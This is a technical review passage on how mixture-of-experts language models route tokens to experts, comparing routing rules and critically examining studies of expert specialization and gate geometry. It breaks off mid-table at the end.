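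In expert choice, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2022, each expert takes the tokens that score highest for it. This makes the loads equal, but one token may get several experts and another none. The 2017 translation gate worked in a similar way.

This causes a problem for models that write from left to right. If an expert has room for two tokens, an earlier token can lose its place to a later one that scores higher. During training, the way the model processes a token can therefore carry information about the words that follow, which the model should be learning to predict. Wang and colleagues calculate that nine layers with 16 experts each, and an average of two experts per token, could leak more than 50 bits per token, while identifying one word in a vocabulary of 32,000 takes only about 15 bits.

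They also found signs of the leak in practice. When experts chose among 512 tokens at a time instead of 8,192, the training loss dropped by about 10 percent, which was suspiciously large. The drop disappeared when they shuffled the tokens across groups before the experts chose. Shuffling kept the groups the same size but separated tokens from their context, which probably explains why the drop disappeared.

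*From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* (Puigcerver et al., 2023) introduced Soft MoE, which replaces discrete choices with weighted averages. Each expert processes a few weighted averages of all the tokens, and each token's output is a weighted average of all the experts' results. Training is smooth and no token is dropped. But every token reaches every expert to some degree, so it is no longer useful to ask which experts ran on a token. The averages also include later tokens, so the original design suits images better than text generation.

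ReLU gates still choose which experts run, but the experts no longer compete with each other. *ReMoE* (Ziteng Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2025) runs every expert whose score is above zero and uses the score as that expert's weight. If experts A, B, C and D score 2, 1, 0 and −1, A and B run with weights of 2 and 1. If C's score rises to 0.01, C also runs, with a weight of 0.01, and the output barely changes. The number of active experts varies between tokens, and a penalty during training keeps the average near a target. With this rule, an expert's absence is easier to interpret because it depends only on that expert's own score, not on how the others scored.

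Hash routing assigns tokens to experts without computing scores. One simple version divides a token's vocabulary number by the number of experts and uses the remainder to pick an expert. With eight experts, tokens 1,042 and 5,042 both leave a remainder of 2, so they share an expert even if one is a German verb and the other a bracket. The grouping has no meaning, even though the rule predicts every choice perfectly.

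### How much the rule affects quality

*Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) tested how much the structure of routing matters in models with about 80 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia text. Each layer had 1,024 experts, each with a single hidden unit. Most of the models used cosine routing, in which the gate compresses the hidden state to 64 numbers and compares the direction of the resulting vector with that of a learned vector for each expert.

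They built five structures around this gate. The simplest chose 12 experts at once. Another chose four, applied them, and chose again from the updated hidden state, for three rounds in total. The other three were variants that added a learned multiplier on the output, varied the number of rounds from layer to layer, or used a separate compression step for each round.

| Model | Perplexity | Runs |
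|---|---|---|
| Five cosine structures | 33.93 to 34.72 | 15 |
| Linear gate | 32.76 | 1 |
| Cosine gate with as many parameters as the linear gate | 33.14 | 1 |
| Cosine gate, one expert per token | 36.14 | 1 |
| Frozen random expert vectors | 35.03 | 1 |
| Hash of the token's position | 36.04 | 1 |
| Dense, same computation per token | 34.49 | 1 |
| Dense, same total parameters | 29.36 | 1 |

Ternovtsii and Bilak used an equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is smaller than a chosen margin. With a margin of about one point of perplexity, all ten pairs of structures passed, though six showed small but detectable differences.

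That one-point margin is wide for these models. The dense model with the same computation per token falls in the middle of the five structures, and the best cosine run beat it by only 0.56 points, so the whole benefit of the mixture would also count as negligible. The result therefore supports only the narrow claim that rearranging cosine routing made little difference in small models whose experts gave little advantage over a dense network. Ternovtsii and Bilak do not claim that it holds for models with billions of parameters.

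The fixed rules, hashing and frozen random vectors, came within about two points of the best cosine run, but both did worse than the dense model. The hash rule that Dai and colleagues tested, which used the token's identity, clearly beat a dense model. Hashing by position does not keep sending the same words to the same expert, which may explain part of the difference between the two hashing results, although the experiments differ in many other ways.

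The experts still contributed to the model's predictions, despite the similar quality. Removing all their outputs from a trained model raised its perplexity from 33.9 to 494.5. Individual experts can matter too. In a companion paper, *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) blocked one expert associated with places, and the probability of geographic words fell by 23 percent on relevant prompts. Blocking a random expert had no effect.

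Ternovtsii and Bilak also compared models trained from different random starting points to see whether the same kinds of experts reappeared. For each expert, they listed the 20 words its output most favored and found the closest match among the other model's experts. The overlap, measured as shared words divided by all distinct words in the two lists, averaged 0.15 for the simplest structure, or about five shared words. They describe this as roughly 500 times the chance level of 0.0003, but that chance level is for one random pair of lists, and they took the best match among 1,024 experts. The best of 1,024 random lists would typically share one word, an overlap of about 0.03. The experts' roles did recur more than chance would predict, with about five or six times the overlap.

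## What counts of routed tokens show about each expert

The simplest way to study a gate is to run text through the model and count which tokens go to which expert, as Qiu and colleagues did when they compared local with global balancing. A count means little without a base rate, the share an expert would get if the gate spread tokens evenly. When a gate picks k of N experts for each token, the base rate is k/N, which is 12.5 percent in OLMoE (8 of 64) and 25 percent in Mixtral 8x7B (2 of 8). An expert that processes a quarter of the tokens in legal text is therefore at twice the base rate in OLMoE but at the base rate in Mixtral.

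### Shares by domain and by word

Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024), in *OLMoE*, defined two measures of this kind. Domain specialization is the share of a domain's tokens for which an expert is among the chosen k:

domain specialization(Eᵢ, D) = N(Eᵢ, D) / N(D)

N(D) is the number of tokens from domain D, and N(Eᵢ, D) is the number of those that go to expert i. Suppose a sample has 1,000 tokens from scientific papers and 9,000 from web pages, and OLMoE sends 500 of the science tokens and 1,125 of the web tokens to one expert. The expert's score, N(Eᵢ, D)/N(D), is 50 percent for science, four times the base rate, and 12.5 percent for the web. Yet web pages supply 1,125 of the expert's 1,625 tokens, or 69 percent. A high score means that a large share of the domain's tokens go to the expert, but most of the expert's tokens may still come from other domains.

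Vocabulary specialization does the same for a single token x:

vocabulary specialization(Eᵢ, x) = N(x, Eᵢ) / N(x)

If "Christ" occurs 20 times and 13 of those go to one expert, that expert's score for the token is 65 percent. For their main results, Muennighoff and colleagues counted only the expert with the highest weight, which lowers the base rate to 1/64, or 1.6 percent. The token x can be either the current input token or the next token.

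Other researchers use the same names for different quantities. In *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025), "vocabulary specialization" measures how varied an expert's own tokens are, so a lower number means a more specialized expert.

### Punctuation, verbs and neighbouring words

Developers have since replaced the models studied in counts from before 2025, but researchers still dispute the conclusions of those counts in later studies. In *ST-MoE* (2022), Zoph and colleagues traced a batch of tokens by hand through a model with an encoder and a decoder, each with six mixture layers of 32 experts. The model had learned to fill in blanks. Its encoder read text with markers in place of some passages, and its decoder wrote each marker followed by the missing words.

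In the encoder, some experts mainly received punctuation, and others received verbs, proper names or numbers. Every encoder layer had at least one expert for the markers. The decoder showed no such pattern. Zoph and colleagues supported this with the entropy of the markers' routing, which is 0 if all markers go to one expert and about 3.5 if they spread evenly over all 32. The entropy fell from 2.2 in the encoder's first mixture layer to 1.2 in its sixth, which is equivalent to an even spread over about three experts. In the decoder it was 3.4 throughout, equivalent to an even spread over about 30.

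Zoph and colleagues suspect that the decoder's text was the cause, because the model balanced it in smaller groups and more of its tokens were markers. Balancing would prevent the decoder from having a single expert for markers. If two of every five tokens are markers, a gate that sends equal numbers of tokens to 32 experts has to spread the markers over about a dozen of them.

A version trained on many languages had experts for numbers and for function words ("for" and the French "pour" went to the same expert), but none for a particular language. Zoph and colleagues again suggest balancing as the reason for the lack of language experts, since each group held only two to four texts. They also warn that they picked their examples from among many experts that showed no clear pattern, so their table cannot show how common specialized experts are. The phrases from 2017 have the same weakness.

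In *Mixtral of Experts*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024) looked for signs that experts specialize in subjects such as mathematics or biology. They counted the tokens routed to each expert in the first, middle and last layers of Mixtral 8x7B, using text from different parts of the Pile. The distribution across experts was nearly the same for physics and mathematics papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers. It differed slightly only for a set of computer-generated mathematics problems.

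A gate can follow a consistent rule and still distribute tokens almost evenly among experts, because most tokens in any subject are ordinary words. Suppose 2 percent of the tokens in biology abstracts are technical terms, and the gate's first choice for all of them is the same one of eight experts. If that expert also gets an average share of the other tokens, its total share rises only from 12.5 to about 14 percent.

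Jiang and colleagues also checked how often consecutive tokens go to the same expert. With random routing, the second token avoids both of the first token's experts with probability 6/8 × 5/7, or 54 percent, and the random figure in the last column follows from this. The ranges cover eight parts of the Pile.

| | Same first choice | At least one expert in common |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.5% | 46% |
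| Layer 0 | 13.6–14.9% | 44.9–49.9% |
| Layer 15 | 23.6–28.4% | 61.6–67.0% |
| Layer 31 | 19.7–26.3% | 44.5–53.6% |

Uneven use of the experts may explain the first layer's figures, because the random figures assume that the gate uses all experts equally. If two experts were the first choice for 20 percent of tokens each and the other six for 10 percent each, unrelated tokens would have the same first choice 14 percent of the time. Mixtral uses its experts too evenly for this to explain the middle layer's figures. In the last layer, neighbouring tokens have the same first choice more often than chance predicts, but they share at least one expert only about as often as chance predicts.

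### Token identity or subject

The strongest claim that experts do not specialise by subject comes from *OpenMoE* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the report on a family of open models with 32 experts per mixture layer. Most of its plots show the third mixture layer, because the researchers saw no large differences between layers. Tokens from different parts of a public training collection spread over the experts in much the same way, and so did tokens from four programming languages. Human languages separated somewhat more. For instance, simplified and traditional Chinese both favoured experts 5 and 16.

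Counts for single tokens showed a much clearer pattern. The token "ed" almost always went to the same few experts, whether it ended "preferred" or "led". The tokens each expert received most often also formed groups. Expert 31 received "can", "will" and "would", while expert 30 received "have", "has" and "had". Xue and colleagues concluded that the gate routes each token by its identity, regardless of context.

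This also explains the few observed domain preferences. Expert 21 received more code and mathematics than other text, but its top tokens were the equals sign, "and" and the line break, some of which are common in code and mathematics. Suppose an expert takes every line break and 10 percent of all other tokens. If line breaks make up 20 percent of code and 2 percent of prose, the expert processes 28 percent of code and about 12 percent of prose. It looks like a code expert, but its gate vector may respond only to line breaks.

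The routing patterns also appeared early in training. Plots of how "ed" and "an" were routed at different stages almost coincided, even though Xue and colleagues had cut the share of code in the data from 52 to 20 percent and changed the training task between those stages. The researchers suggest that once a token usually goes to one expert, sending it to another raises the loss, so training pushes it back to the first.

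The plots are evidence that token identity strongly influences routing, but "regardless of context" is an overstatement. If 80 percent of a token's occurrences go to one expert, context may still determine where the other 20 percent go. The examples were also tokens like "ed" and "an", whose meaning hardly varies with context.

Muennighoff and colleagues found that much of OLMoE's routing settles early in training, though a good part of it keeps changing. They compared the experts chosen by partly trained versions of the model with those chosen by the finished one. After 1 percent of training, up to about 60 percent of the choices matched, against 12.5 percent expected by chance. After 40 percent of training, up to about 80 percent matched. The first layer settled far more slowly than the rest.

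OLMoE's experts specialized by domain, unlike those in OpenMoE and Mixtral. Many processed tokens from specific kinds of text at rates far above or below the base rate. One expert in the first layer processed nearly every token from scientific papers on arXiv, a public archive. The model used its experts much more evenly on text from a general web crawl.

The words each expert received make this less of a contradiction. The table gives examples from layer 7, counted on web text, excluding tokens that occurred fewer than ten times. The percentages are vocabulary specialization for the token just read.

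| Expert | Tokens with a high score |
|---|---|
| 3 | brother (91%), daughter (78%), father (72%), wife (70%) |
| 43 | Armenian (100%), Iraq (95%), Lebanon (90%), Singapore (88%) |
| 4 | sq (89%), Main (70%), YR (63%), PCR (46%), tomb (45%) |
| 0 | pills (92%), mg (85%), login (82%), Essay (81%), password (81%) |

Expert 3 was among the three busiest experts in that layer for books, where family words are common. Expert 4, which seems to handle measurements, was busy on both code and scientific papers. Muennighoff and colleagues conclude that domain and vocabulary specialization are closely linked, because each domain has its own typical words. An expert can thus stand out on a domain for the reason Xue and colleagues gave.

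Such lists need careful labels. Expert 0's tokens relate to pills, passwords and essays for sale, which are typical of spam pages, though they don't belong to any school subject. Some of the 100 percent scores may also be due to luck. A token that goes to an expert 80 percent of the time has about one chance in nine of going there on all of its first ten appearances.

In OLMoE's later layers, the choice of expert depended more on the word the model was about to predict than on the word it had just read. A list of only the words read therefore leaves out part of the pattern.

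### One word in two senses

Comparing the same word in different contexts tests more directly whether the gate's choice depends only on the word's identity. Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Specialization in MoE Appears with Scale*, used about 1,000 pairs of sentences that share a word, with the same sense in some pairs and different senses in others. They asked each model to define the word in its sentence, added an opening line of reasoning that ended with the word, and counted how many experts the two prompts had in common at each layer.

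Since the models choose different numbers of experts, they rescaled the overlap:

score = (observed − expected) / (maximum − expected)

DeepSeek-R1 picks 8 of 256 routed experts, so two random sets share 8 × 8/256, or 0.25 experts on average. If two prompts share four experts, subtracting this chance overlap from both the four shared and the eight possible gives a score of 3.75/7.75, or about 0.48. Mixtral 8x7B picks 2 of 8 experts, so two random pairs share 0.5 experts on average, and one shared expert gives a score of 0.5/1.5, or about 0.33.

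Overlap was lower when the senses differed, in DeepSeek-R1 and in both Mixtral models tested (p < 0.001 for each, averaged over layers). The gap was widest in the middle layers and in DeepSeek-R1. Mixtral's gates therefore respond to something about a word's use, even though the counts by subject were flat. In 2026, Ternovtsii and Bilak reported a more extreme case in one of their small models, where 86 percent of the experts for "bank" differed between a river context and a financial one.

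It is less certain that the gates respond to meaning itself. Sentences that use a word in the same sense may also have similar surrounding text, which could raise the overlap. The title's claim about scale is weaker still, because it rests on three models that differ in training and number of experts as well as size. Olson and colleagues acknowledge that having more experts could explain the difference.

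They also report experts for reasoning in DeepSeek-R1. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits hidden states into many rarely active features, and found a feature that responds to "Wait", "probably" and "attempt" in the model's reasoning about a simulated laboratory. Five experts appeared in the lists for at least half of ten such tokens. But three of the five, experts 81, 89 and 138, also often received words such as "reactor" and "microscope". These experts may simply have run often throughout the text, which can't be checked without a base rate.

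### A standing committee

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, argue that a few experts dominate in every subject. They ran OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B on MMLU and grouped the exam's 57 subjects into nine domains, such as physics, humanities and law with business. They then looked in each layer for what they call a standing committee:

1. Record the gate's weights for each question, at the last token of the prompt unless stated otherwise.
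2. Leave out any domain whose questions don't form a clear cluster of their own.
3. Average the weights within each domain and rank the experts.
4. Keep the experts that rank in the top k in more than 80 percent of domains, which means at least eight if all nine remain.
5. Of these, keep every expert that no other beats on both average rank and steadiness of rank.

If three candidates have average ranks of 2, 3 and 4 and variances of 1, 0.5 and 2, the first two form the committee. The third is left out because both of the others have a lower average rank and a lower variance.

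To compare two domains, Wang and colleagues divided the number of top-k experts the domains share by the number of distinct experts in their two lists. The average was 0.87 in all three models. For lists of eight, sharing seven gives 7/9, or 0.78, so most pairs of domains shared seven or eight. The lowest value, in one layer of Qwen3, was 0.53. Two random lists of eight from 64 experts would typically share one, which gives a score of about 0.07.

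The committees had one to five members, and the largest share of weight any of them held was 70.5 percent. The definition guarantees a small committee, because with nine domains and eight places in each list, at most nine experts can appear in eight of the lists. The share of weight is also less striking than it seems, because if the same k experts ran on every question with equal weights, m of them would hold m/k of the total. The last column gives m/k.

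| Model and layer | Committee | Chosen per token | Weight held | With equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, 8 | 2 | 8 | 29.7% | 25% |
| OLMoE, 16 | 3 | 8 | 44.0% | 37.5% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 11 | 3 | 6 | 60.7% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 19 | 4 | 6 | 70.5% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 33 | 5 | 8 | 67.0% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 46 | 3 | 8 | 50.9% | 37.5% |

The committee's members hold somewhat more than an equal share among the chosen experts. The main finding is that the gate chose nearly the same k of its N experts whatever the subject. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, supports this. If the same k experts always shared the weight equally, it would be 1 − k/N, which is 0.875 for OLMoE, 0.906 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 0.938 for Qwen3. The reported averages are 0.896, 0.921 and 0.947. Wang and colleagues take Qwen3's higher value as a sign that larger pools of experts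 are more centralized, but the formula alone would produce nearly all the increase.

One objection is that the last token may not be representative of the rest of the prompt. Multiple-choice prompts often end in the same words, such as "Answer:", and the next token is nearly always a letter from A to D. If a gate chooses experts based on the token just read or the one about to come, it would choose the same experts for law and chemistry at that point, even if it chose different ones everywhere else. Muennighoff and colleagues counted all tokens of ordinary web text in OLMoE, one of the same models, and found fairly balanced use of its experts.

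Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis of DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 1,000 web texts in ten languages, which have no common ending, and again found committees of one to four experts, so small committees do not require exam questions. The texts were grouped by language instead of subject, however, and the paper gives no overlap between the groups. Only 8 of the 28 committee places on web text went to experts from the exam committees of the same layers. Chance would produce about one match, so there is some continuity, but a core that served every kind of input should have matched far more often.

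The committee's membership also changed with the number of experts run per token. When Wang and colleagues reduced that number in OLMoE from eight to six, only 39 percent of the original members remained. With four experts, 17 percent remained, and with 12 or 16, fewer than 30 percent did.

They also found that the words sent to committee experts included "the", "in", "Which" and "Suppose". They infer that the committee handles grammar and reasoning while other experts hold specialist knowledge. But they counted a word only if it repeatedly activated an expert in at least three domains. Common words easily meet that condition and the name of a chemical seldom could, so the rule biases the result towards this division.

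The last piece of evidence is an ablation in which disabling the committee in a single layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite cut correct answers on MMLU from 39 percent to between 3 and 19 percent, depending on the layer. The share of questions without an answer rose from 3 percent to at least 33 percent. These experts clearly matter for answering exam questions, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not disable equally used experts outside the committee for comparison. In the worst case, only about 5 percent of the answers given were right, far below the 25 percent expected from guessing. The ablation may therefore have damaged the form of the answers more than the model's knowledge. It also does not test whether the same experts serve every subject at other tokens, so the objection remains.

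### Why the counts disagree

Some of the disagreement reflects real differences between models. Muennighoff and colleagues applied their own method to Mixtral and found as little specialization as Jiang and colleagues had, so the counting method does not explain the contrast with OLMoE. Like Xue and colleagues, they suggest the reason is that Mistral AI probably built Mixtral from copies of a trained dense model. Experts that start out identical are less likely to diverge. DeepSeekMoE, which was trained from scratch, showed the same strong link between token and expert as OpenMoE.

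Results also depend on the layer studied. A study of one early layer would miss the wider gap between word senses that Olson and colleagues found in the middle layers of their models, and the greater influence of the next word in OLMoE's later layers. Token position can matter even more, as the committee study shows. An average over all tokens mostly reflects common words, while a measurement at the last token covers only the routing just before the answer.

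Domain labels are perhaps the least consistent part of these designs. For Muennighoff and colleagues, a domain is a source such as GitHub or a set of books, with its own symbols and layout. The nine domains of the committee study are all English exam questions in the same format. A gate that responds to layout would easily separate Muennighoff's domains but hardly separate the committee study's at all. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) found that routing on parts of the Pile stayed close to each part's share of the text. That can be true overall even if a few experts are far from those shares.

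Comparing where the gate sends the same token in different domains would separate the effect of subject from that of vocabulary. If line breaks in code and in novels go to the same experts, an expert may receive more tokens from code only because code contains more line breaks. If they go to different experts, the gate is responding to something in the context, though the counts alone would not show what it is.

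## How the gate depends on the model's hidden states

A word's identity, context and subject can affect a gate's choice only through the token's hidden state. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) conclude that specialization comes from how a model arranges its hidden states, not from the gate. They start from the fact that most gates are linear.

### Similar states get similar scores

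Stack the experts' vectors βᵢ as the rows of a matrix W. The scores for a hidden state x are then Wx plus the constants αᵢ, which cancel out when we compare two tokens. The scores for x and x′ differ by W(x − x′), so

‖Wx − Wx′‖ ≤ ‖W‖ · ‖x − x′‖

Here ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector, so if two hidden states are close together, their scores must be close too.

Suppose hidden states have only two entries, and two experts have the vectors β_A = (1, 0) and β_B = (−1, 0). The state (2, 1) gets scores of 2 and −2, and the nearby state (2.1, 1.2) gets 2.1 and −2.1. A top-1 gate picks A for both.

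Close scores can still lead to different experts. The states (0.01, 1) and (−0.01, 1) are 0.02 apart, but the gate picks expert A for the first and expert B for the second. The choice is certain to stay the same only if every score moves by less than half the gap between the lowest score chosen and the highest score skipped.

The first proposition that Wang and colleagues prove is a refined version of this bound:

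‖Wx − Wx′‖ ≤ ‖WΠ‖ · ‖Π(x − x′)‖ + ‖W(I − Π)(x − x′)‖

Π keeps only the r directions that account for most of the size of the hidden states in a sample, and I − Π keeps the rest. The last term is small if tokens hardly differ outside the main directions. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite this was true with r = 1,200. The actual differences in scores were far below the bound, although Wang and colleagues call it tight. The leftover directions matter more than their size suggests. When the researchers kept only 1,200 of 2,048 directions, the top-ranked expert usually stayed the same, but more than 40 percent of tokens got a different expert in sixth place.

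### Different states can share experts

The converse of the bound is false, since hidden states that are far apart can have identical scores. In the example, (2, 1) and (2, 50) have the same scores because neither expert's score depends on the second entry. The state (7, −3) has different scores from these two but also goes to expert A.

Similarity of hidden states is sufficient to explain similar expert use, apart from close calls like the one above, but it is not necessary. Wang and colleagues compared all pairs of tokens within 16 web texts, in the middle layers of five models. Pairs with close hidden states had close scores, while distant pairs had scores that ranged from close to far apart. In their abstract, Wang and colleagues call similarity of hidden states "both necessary and sufficient", but they say later in the paper that tokens with different hidden states can use similar experts.

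The claim that similar hidden states are necessary would hold for gate scores if we measured similarity only along the directions that affect those scores. But the claim would then be nearly true by definition, because the hidden state's components along those directions determine the scores.

In *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) split each hidden state exactly into a visible part, which determines the gate's scores, and a blind part, which has no effect on them. In the example, the first entry is visible and the second is blind. A real gate has far fewer experts than the hidden state has dimensions, so most of the space is blind. With 128 experts and hidden states of 2,688 numbers, as in the Indic-first model described earlier, at least 2,560 dimensions have no effect on that layer's scores.

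Ye and colleagues then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the top-ranked expert from each part. The probes were right about 99 percent of the time with the visible part, as expected, and about 67 percent of the time with the blind part, even though the blind part cannot influence the choice at that layer. The two parts tend to vary together in real text, so a feature can predict a gate's choice well without causing it.

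The part of the hidden state that does not affect a layer's gate predicted the top expert at the next layer 65 to 75 percent of the time, compared with about 35 percent for the part that does. Each layer's gate depends on different directions in the hidden state, and attention and the experts change that state between one gate and the next.

### The same word, the same problem, the same prompt

To test the effect of context, Wang and colleagues put "apple" into an everyday text and a programming text and ran both through gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The experts selected for the word were largely the same in the first layer and overlapped less in later ones. They got a similar result with a six-token sentence in everyday and medical contexts. These are single examples, but they agree with the larger word-sense test by Olson and colleagues. Wang and colleagues suspect that OpenMoE's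 routing looked independent of context because the model was undertrained.

Ye and colleagues similarly examined 500 colons in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The sequence of top-ranked experts through the model's 48 layers differed visibly between colons in Python type annotations, colons that introduce something and colons in times of day.

Wang and colleagues compared 100 web texts with 100 mathematical texts. Pairs from the same collection had more similar average hidden states than pairs from different collections, and texts with more similar average hidden states used more similar experts. This explains how counts of expert use can show domain specialization even if the gate has no separate mechanism for identifying domains.

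The authors then argue that the patterns become hard to interpret on closer inspection. In one experiment, they took solutions that 60 models had written to 30 problems from the February 2025 HMMT mathematics competition, and recorded which experts these texts activated in three mixtures. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that together accounted for 80 percent of the gate's choices. To compare two solutions, they divided the number of experts the two sets shared by the number that appeared in at least one of them. This overlap was about 60 percent for solutions to the same problem by different models, and about the same for solutions to different problems by the same model. It was much higher for repeated solutions to one problem by one model.

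A model's style, notation and approach therefore affected routing about as much as the problem did. The problem may still have had an effect, but testing this would require comparing these figures with pairs that differ in both problem and author. The 60 percent overlap also needs a base rate, because sets that cover 80 percent of the choices can be large. Two random sets that each contained three quarters of the experts would also overlap by 60 percent.

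Another experiment gave Ling-mini, an instruction-following model, three pairs of prompts. One pair asked about different concepts in the same style, another asked for the same concept in plain and in mathematical language, and the third asked for competition problems to be solved in different languages. Expert use was nearly identical within each pair while the model processed the prompts. Once it began to write, the similarity stayed high for some pairs and fell sharply for others. Paired prompts like these can share most of their wording while the answers differ in every sentence, which would help explain the drop. Routing on the prompt alone is therefore a poor guide to routing on the answer.

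In the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, two unrelated prompts, a question from a difficult academic exam and a passage about the history of Wimbledon, surprisingly used nearly the same experts. To check how general this was, Wang and colleagues ran one handwritten paragraph through the model and identified the 12 of 32 experts it used most in the last layers. Removing the other 20 from up to two layers raised the loss on prompts from four subjects by less than 10 percent. The loss rose substantially when the texts included the model's answers, so the removed experts still had some use.

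The likely cause is that gpt-oss-20b begins its answers in much the same way. Both examples in the paper open with a marker for the model's reasoning, followed by "We need to". If late hidden states already represent the coming answer, they will be alike even for very different prompts. Two checks support this explanation. Removing the chat template, the fixed text that marks the user's and the model's turns, reduced the similarity, and a version of ERNIE-4.5 that follows instructions but does not write out its reasoning showed no comparable collapse.

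Hidden states also affect how concentrated a gate's weights are. When Wang and colleagues shuffled or reversed the tokens in 16 web texts, the highest softmax weight per token was lower on average than in the original texts. They attribute this to disordered text producing hidden states that align less well with the gate's vectors, which makes the scores more even. They present this as a way to detect unusual inputs, but a difference in averages on scrambled text doesn't show that such a detector would work.

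### What balancing does to a shared direction

Hidden states in the same layer often share a large component. In gpt-oss-20b, this component grows with depth. A balancing loss discourages the gate from responding to the shared component. Wang and colleagues' second proposition describes what the gate should learn instead.

They write each hidden state as x = μ + ξ, where μ is the same for every token and the differences ξ average out to zero. When scores are small, the softmax weight of expert i is roughly

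gᵢ ≈ 1/N + (sᵢ − s̄)/N

where N is the number of experts and s̄ is their average score. Averaged over tokens, the ξ terms cancel and sᵢ becomes βᵢ · μ. The average weights are therefore equal only if βᵢ · μ is the same for every expert. With two experts, if β_A · μ is 0.3 and β_B · μ is 0.1, the average weights are about 0.55 and 0.45. Balance requires the two products to be equal, but they don't have to be zero.

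The proof relies on strong simplifications. It assumes that scores are small and that balancing is the gate's only goal, and its loss compares only average softmax weights with equal shares, without counting the tokens each expert receives. Wang and colleagues therefore expect real models to show the effect only partially. Their gate has no constants αᵢ. Adding them would give it another way to balance the load, because a lower αᵢ can offset a larger βᵢ · μ.

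That may be relevant to their evidence. In gpt-oss-20b, which they describe as trained with a balancing loss, the gates responded weakly to the shared direction. The gates in Trinity-Mini and Moonlight, which were balanced by a bias instead, did not show this weak response. A selection bias works much like a constant αᵢ, so it makes a weak response to the shared direction less necessary. However, both models also used a different optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates, and in Trinity-Mini the hidden states did not grow more alike with depth, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the balancing loss.

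Qiu and colleagues found that balancing over small groups of text weakens specialization, and Wang and colleagues also suggest that the proposition explains why. In a micro-batch of code, whatever all the tokens share is part of μ, so the loss discourages the gate from using it. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation because that would require training models from scratch.

Subtracting the shared component μ from the hidden state x before it reaches a linear gate does nothing that αᵢ could not do, because βᵢ · (x − μ) equals βᵢ · x minus a constant. *Beyond Magnitude* (Xiros, Damianos and colleagues, 2026) introduces a nonlinear gate that uses a running average of hidden states. The gate compares each expert's response to the token with its response to the average, after scaling the vectors to unit length. In small models with one expert per token, it raised average accuracy on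 nine tests from 41.6 to 42.2 percent. The new gate differs from the standard one in several ways, so the gain may not come from removing the average.

### Gates and experts learn from the same tokens

A gate's vectors do not develop independently of its experts. Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, point out that an expert's first operation is also a set of dot products with the hidden state. If one of its neurons has the weight vector u, it computes u · x, just as the gate computes βᵢ · x. By the chain rule, the gradients for one token are

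∂L/∂u = δ x and ∂L/∂βᵢ = γ x

where L is the model's training loss and δ and γ are single numbers. Each update therefore moves both vectors along the same direction, x. If the gate applies softmax only after choosing, a skipped expert receives neither update. Over training, the gate vector and the expert's neurons accumulate weighted sums of the same hidden states.

But the weights in these sums can differ. Suppose an expert receives the states (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the gate adds both, its vector becomes (1, 1). If a neuron adds the first and subtracts the second, its vector becomes (1, −1), perpendicular to the gate's. The optimizer AdamW also rescales each coordinate separately. Ahrac and colleagues accept that the shared gradients make alignment plausible but don't guarantee it.

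Their measurements partly support it. In all three models tested, selected experts with higher gate scores tended to respond more strongly to the token, on a sample of 1,000 Wikipedia titles. A stricter test compared how strongly selected and skipped experts responded to the same tokens in each of their two input matrices. In OLMoE, the selected experts responded more strongly in both matrices in all 16 layers. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, they did so in one matrix in all 48 layers, but in the other in only 13. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, they did so in one matrix in 39 of 40 layers and in the other in 22.

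Ahrac and colleagues also removed the gate's direction from the selected experts' inputs in OLMoE, without changing which experts ran. In 15 of 16 layers, this raised the loss 1.6 to 54 times as much as removing a control direction did, based on the median of 32 controls. Experts evidently use some of the information that led the gate to select them. But the gate's direction had the largest effect of all 33 directions in only one layer.

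Ahrac and colleagues trained two models of about a billion parameters, one with a balancing loss and one with a selection bias. They measured the cosine similarity between gate vectors, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was 0.57 to 0.63 with the loss and 0.13 to 0.32 with the bias. They conclude that the loss erodes the differences between experts.

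There are two reasons to doubt this reading. First, a component that all gate vectors share can raise their similarity but, as explained earlier, does not affect which experts are chosen. The vectors (1, 3) and (−1, 3) have a similarity of 0.8, but without the shared 3 they would point in opposite directions. Second, the model with the balancing loss also had a z-loss. For any token, the balancing loss's gradients on the scores add up to zero, so with plain gradient descent it cannot push all the gate vectors the same way. The z-loss can, because it usually lowers every score. It may therefore account for much of the similarity, although AdamW's rescaling makes this less certain.

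If gate vectors mostly summarize past tokens, a plain average might replace them. Ahrac and colleagues built a gate that keeps a running average of each expert's hidden states and sends a token to the experts whose averages point in the directions most similar to the token's own hidden state, adjusted by a bias for balance. Its training perplexity was 15.40, against 15.01 for a learned gate with the same kind of bias, and its loads were more even. Ahrac and colleagues interpret the small gap as a sign that averages capture much of what a gate learns. But the gap is hard to interpret without a fixed rule for comparison, because even the hash rule that Dai and colleagues tested achieved most of the gain of a learned gate.

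### Gate weights as a description of a text

If gate weights reflect hidden states, they should also show which texts are alike. Li and Zhou (2024), in *Your Mixture-of-Experts LLM Is Secretly an Embedding Model For Free*, used them as an embedding, a list of numbers meant to be similar for similar texts. They took the softmax weights of all the experts at a text's last token, including experts that did not run, and joined the weights from every layer into one list. For OLMoE, which has 16 layers of 64 experts, this gives 1,024 numbers. They compared this embedding with the usual choice, the last layer's hidden state, on six kinds of task, such as clustering and judging similarity.

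| Model and input | Hidden state | Gate weights | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
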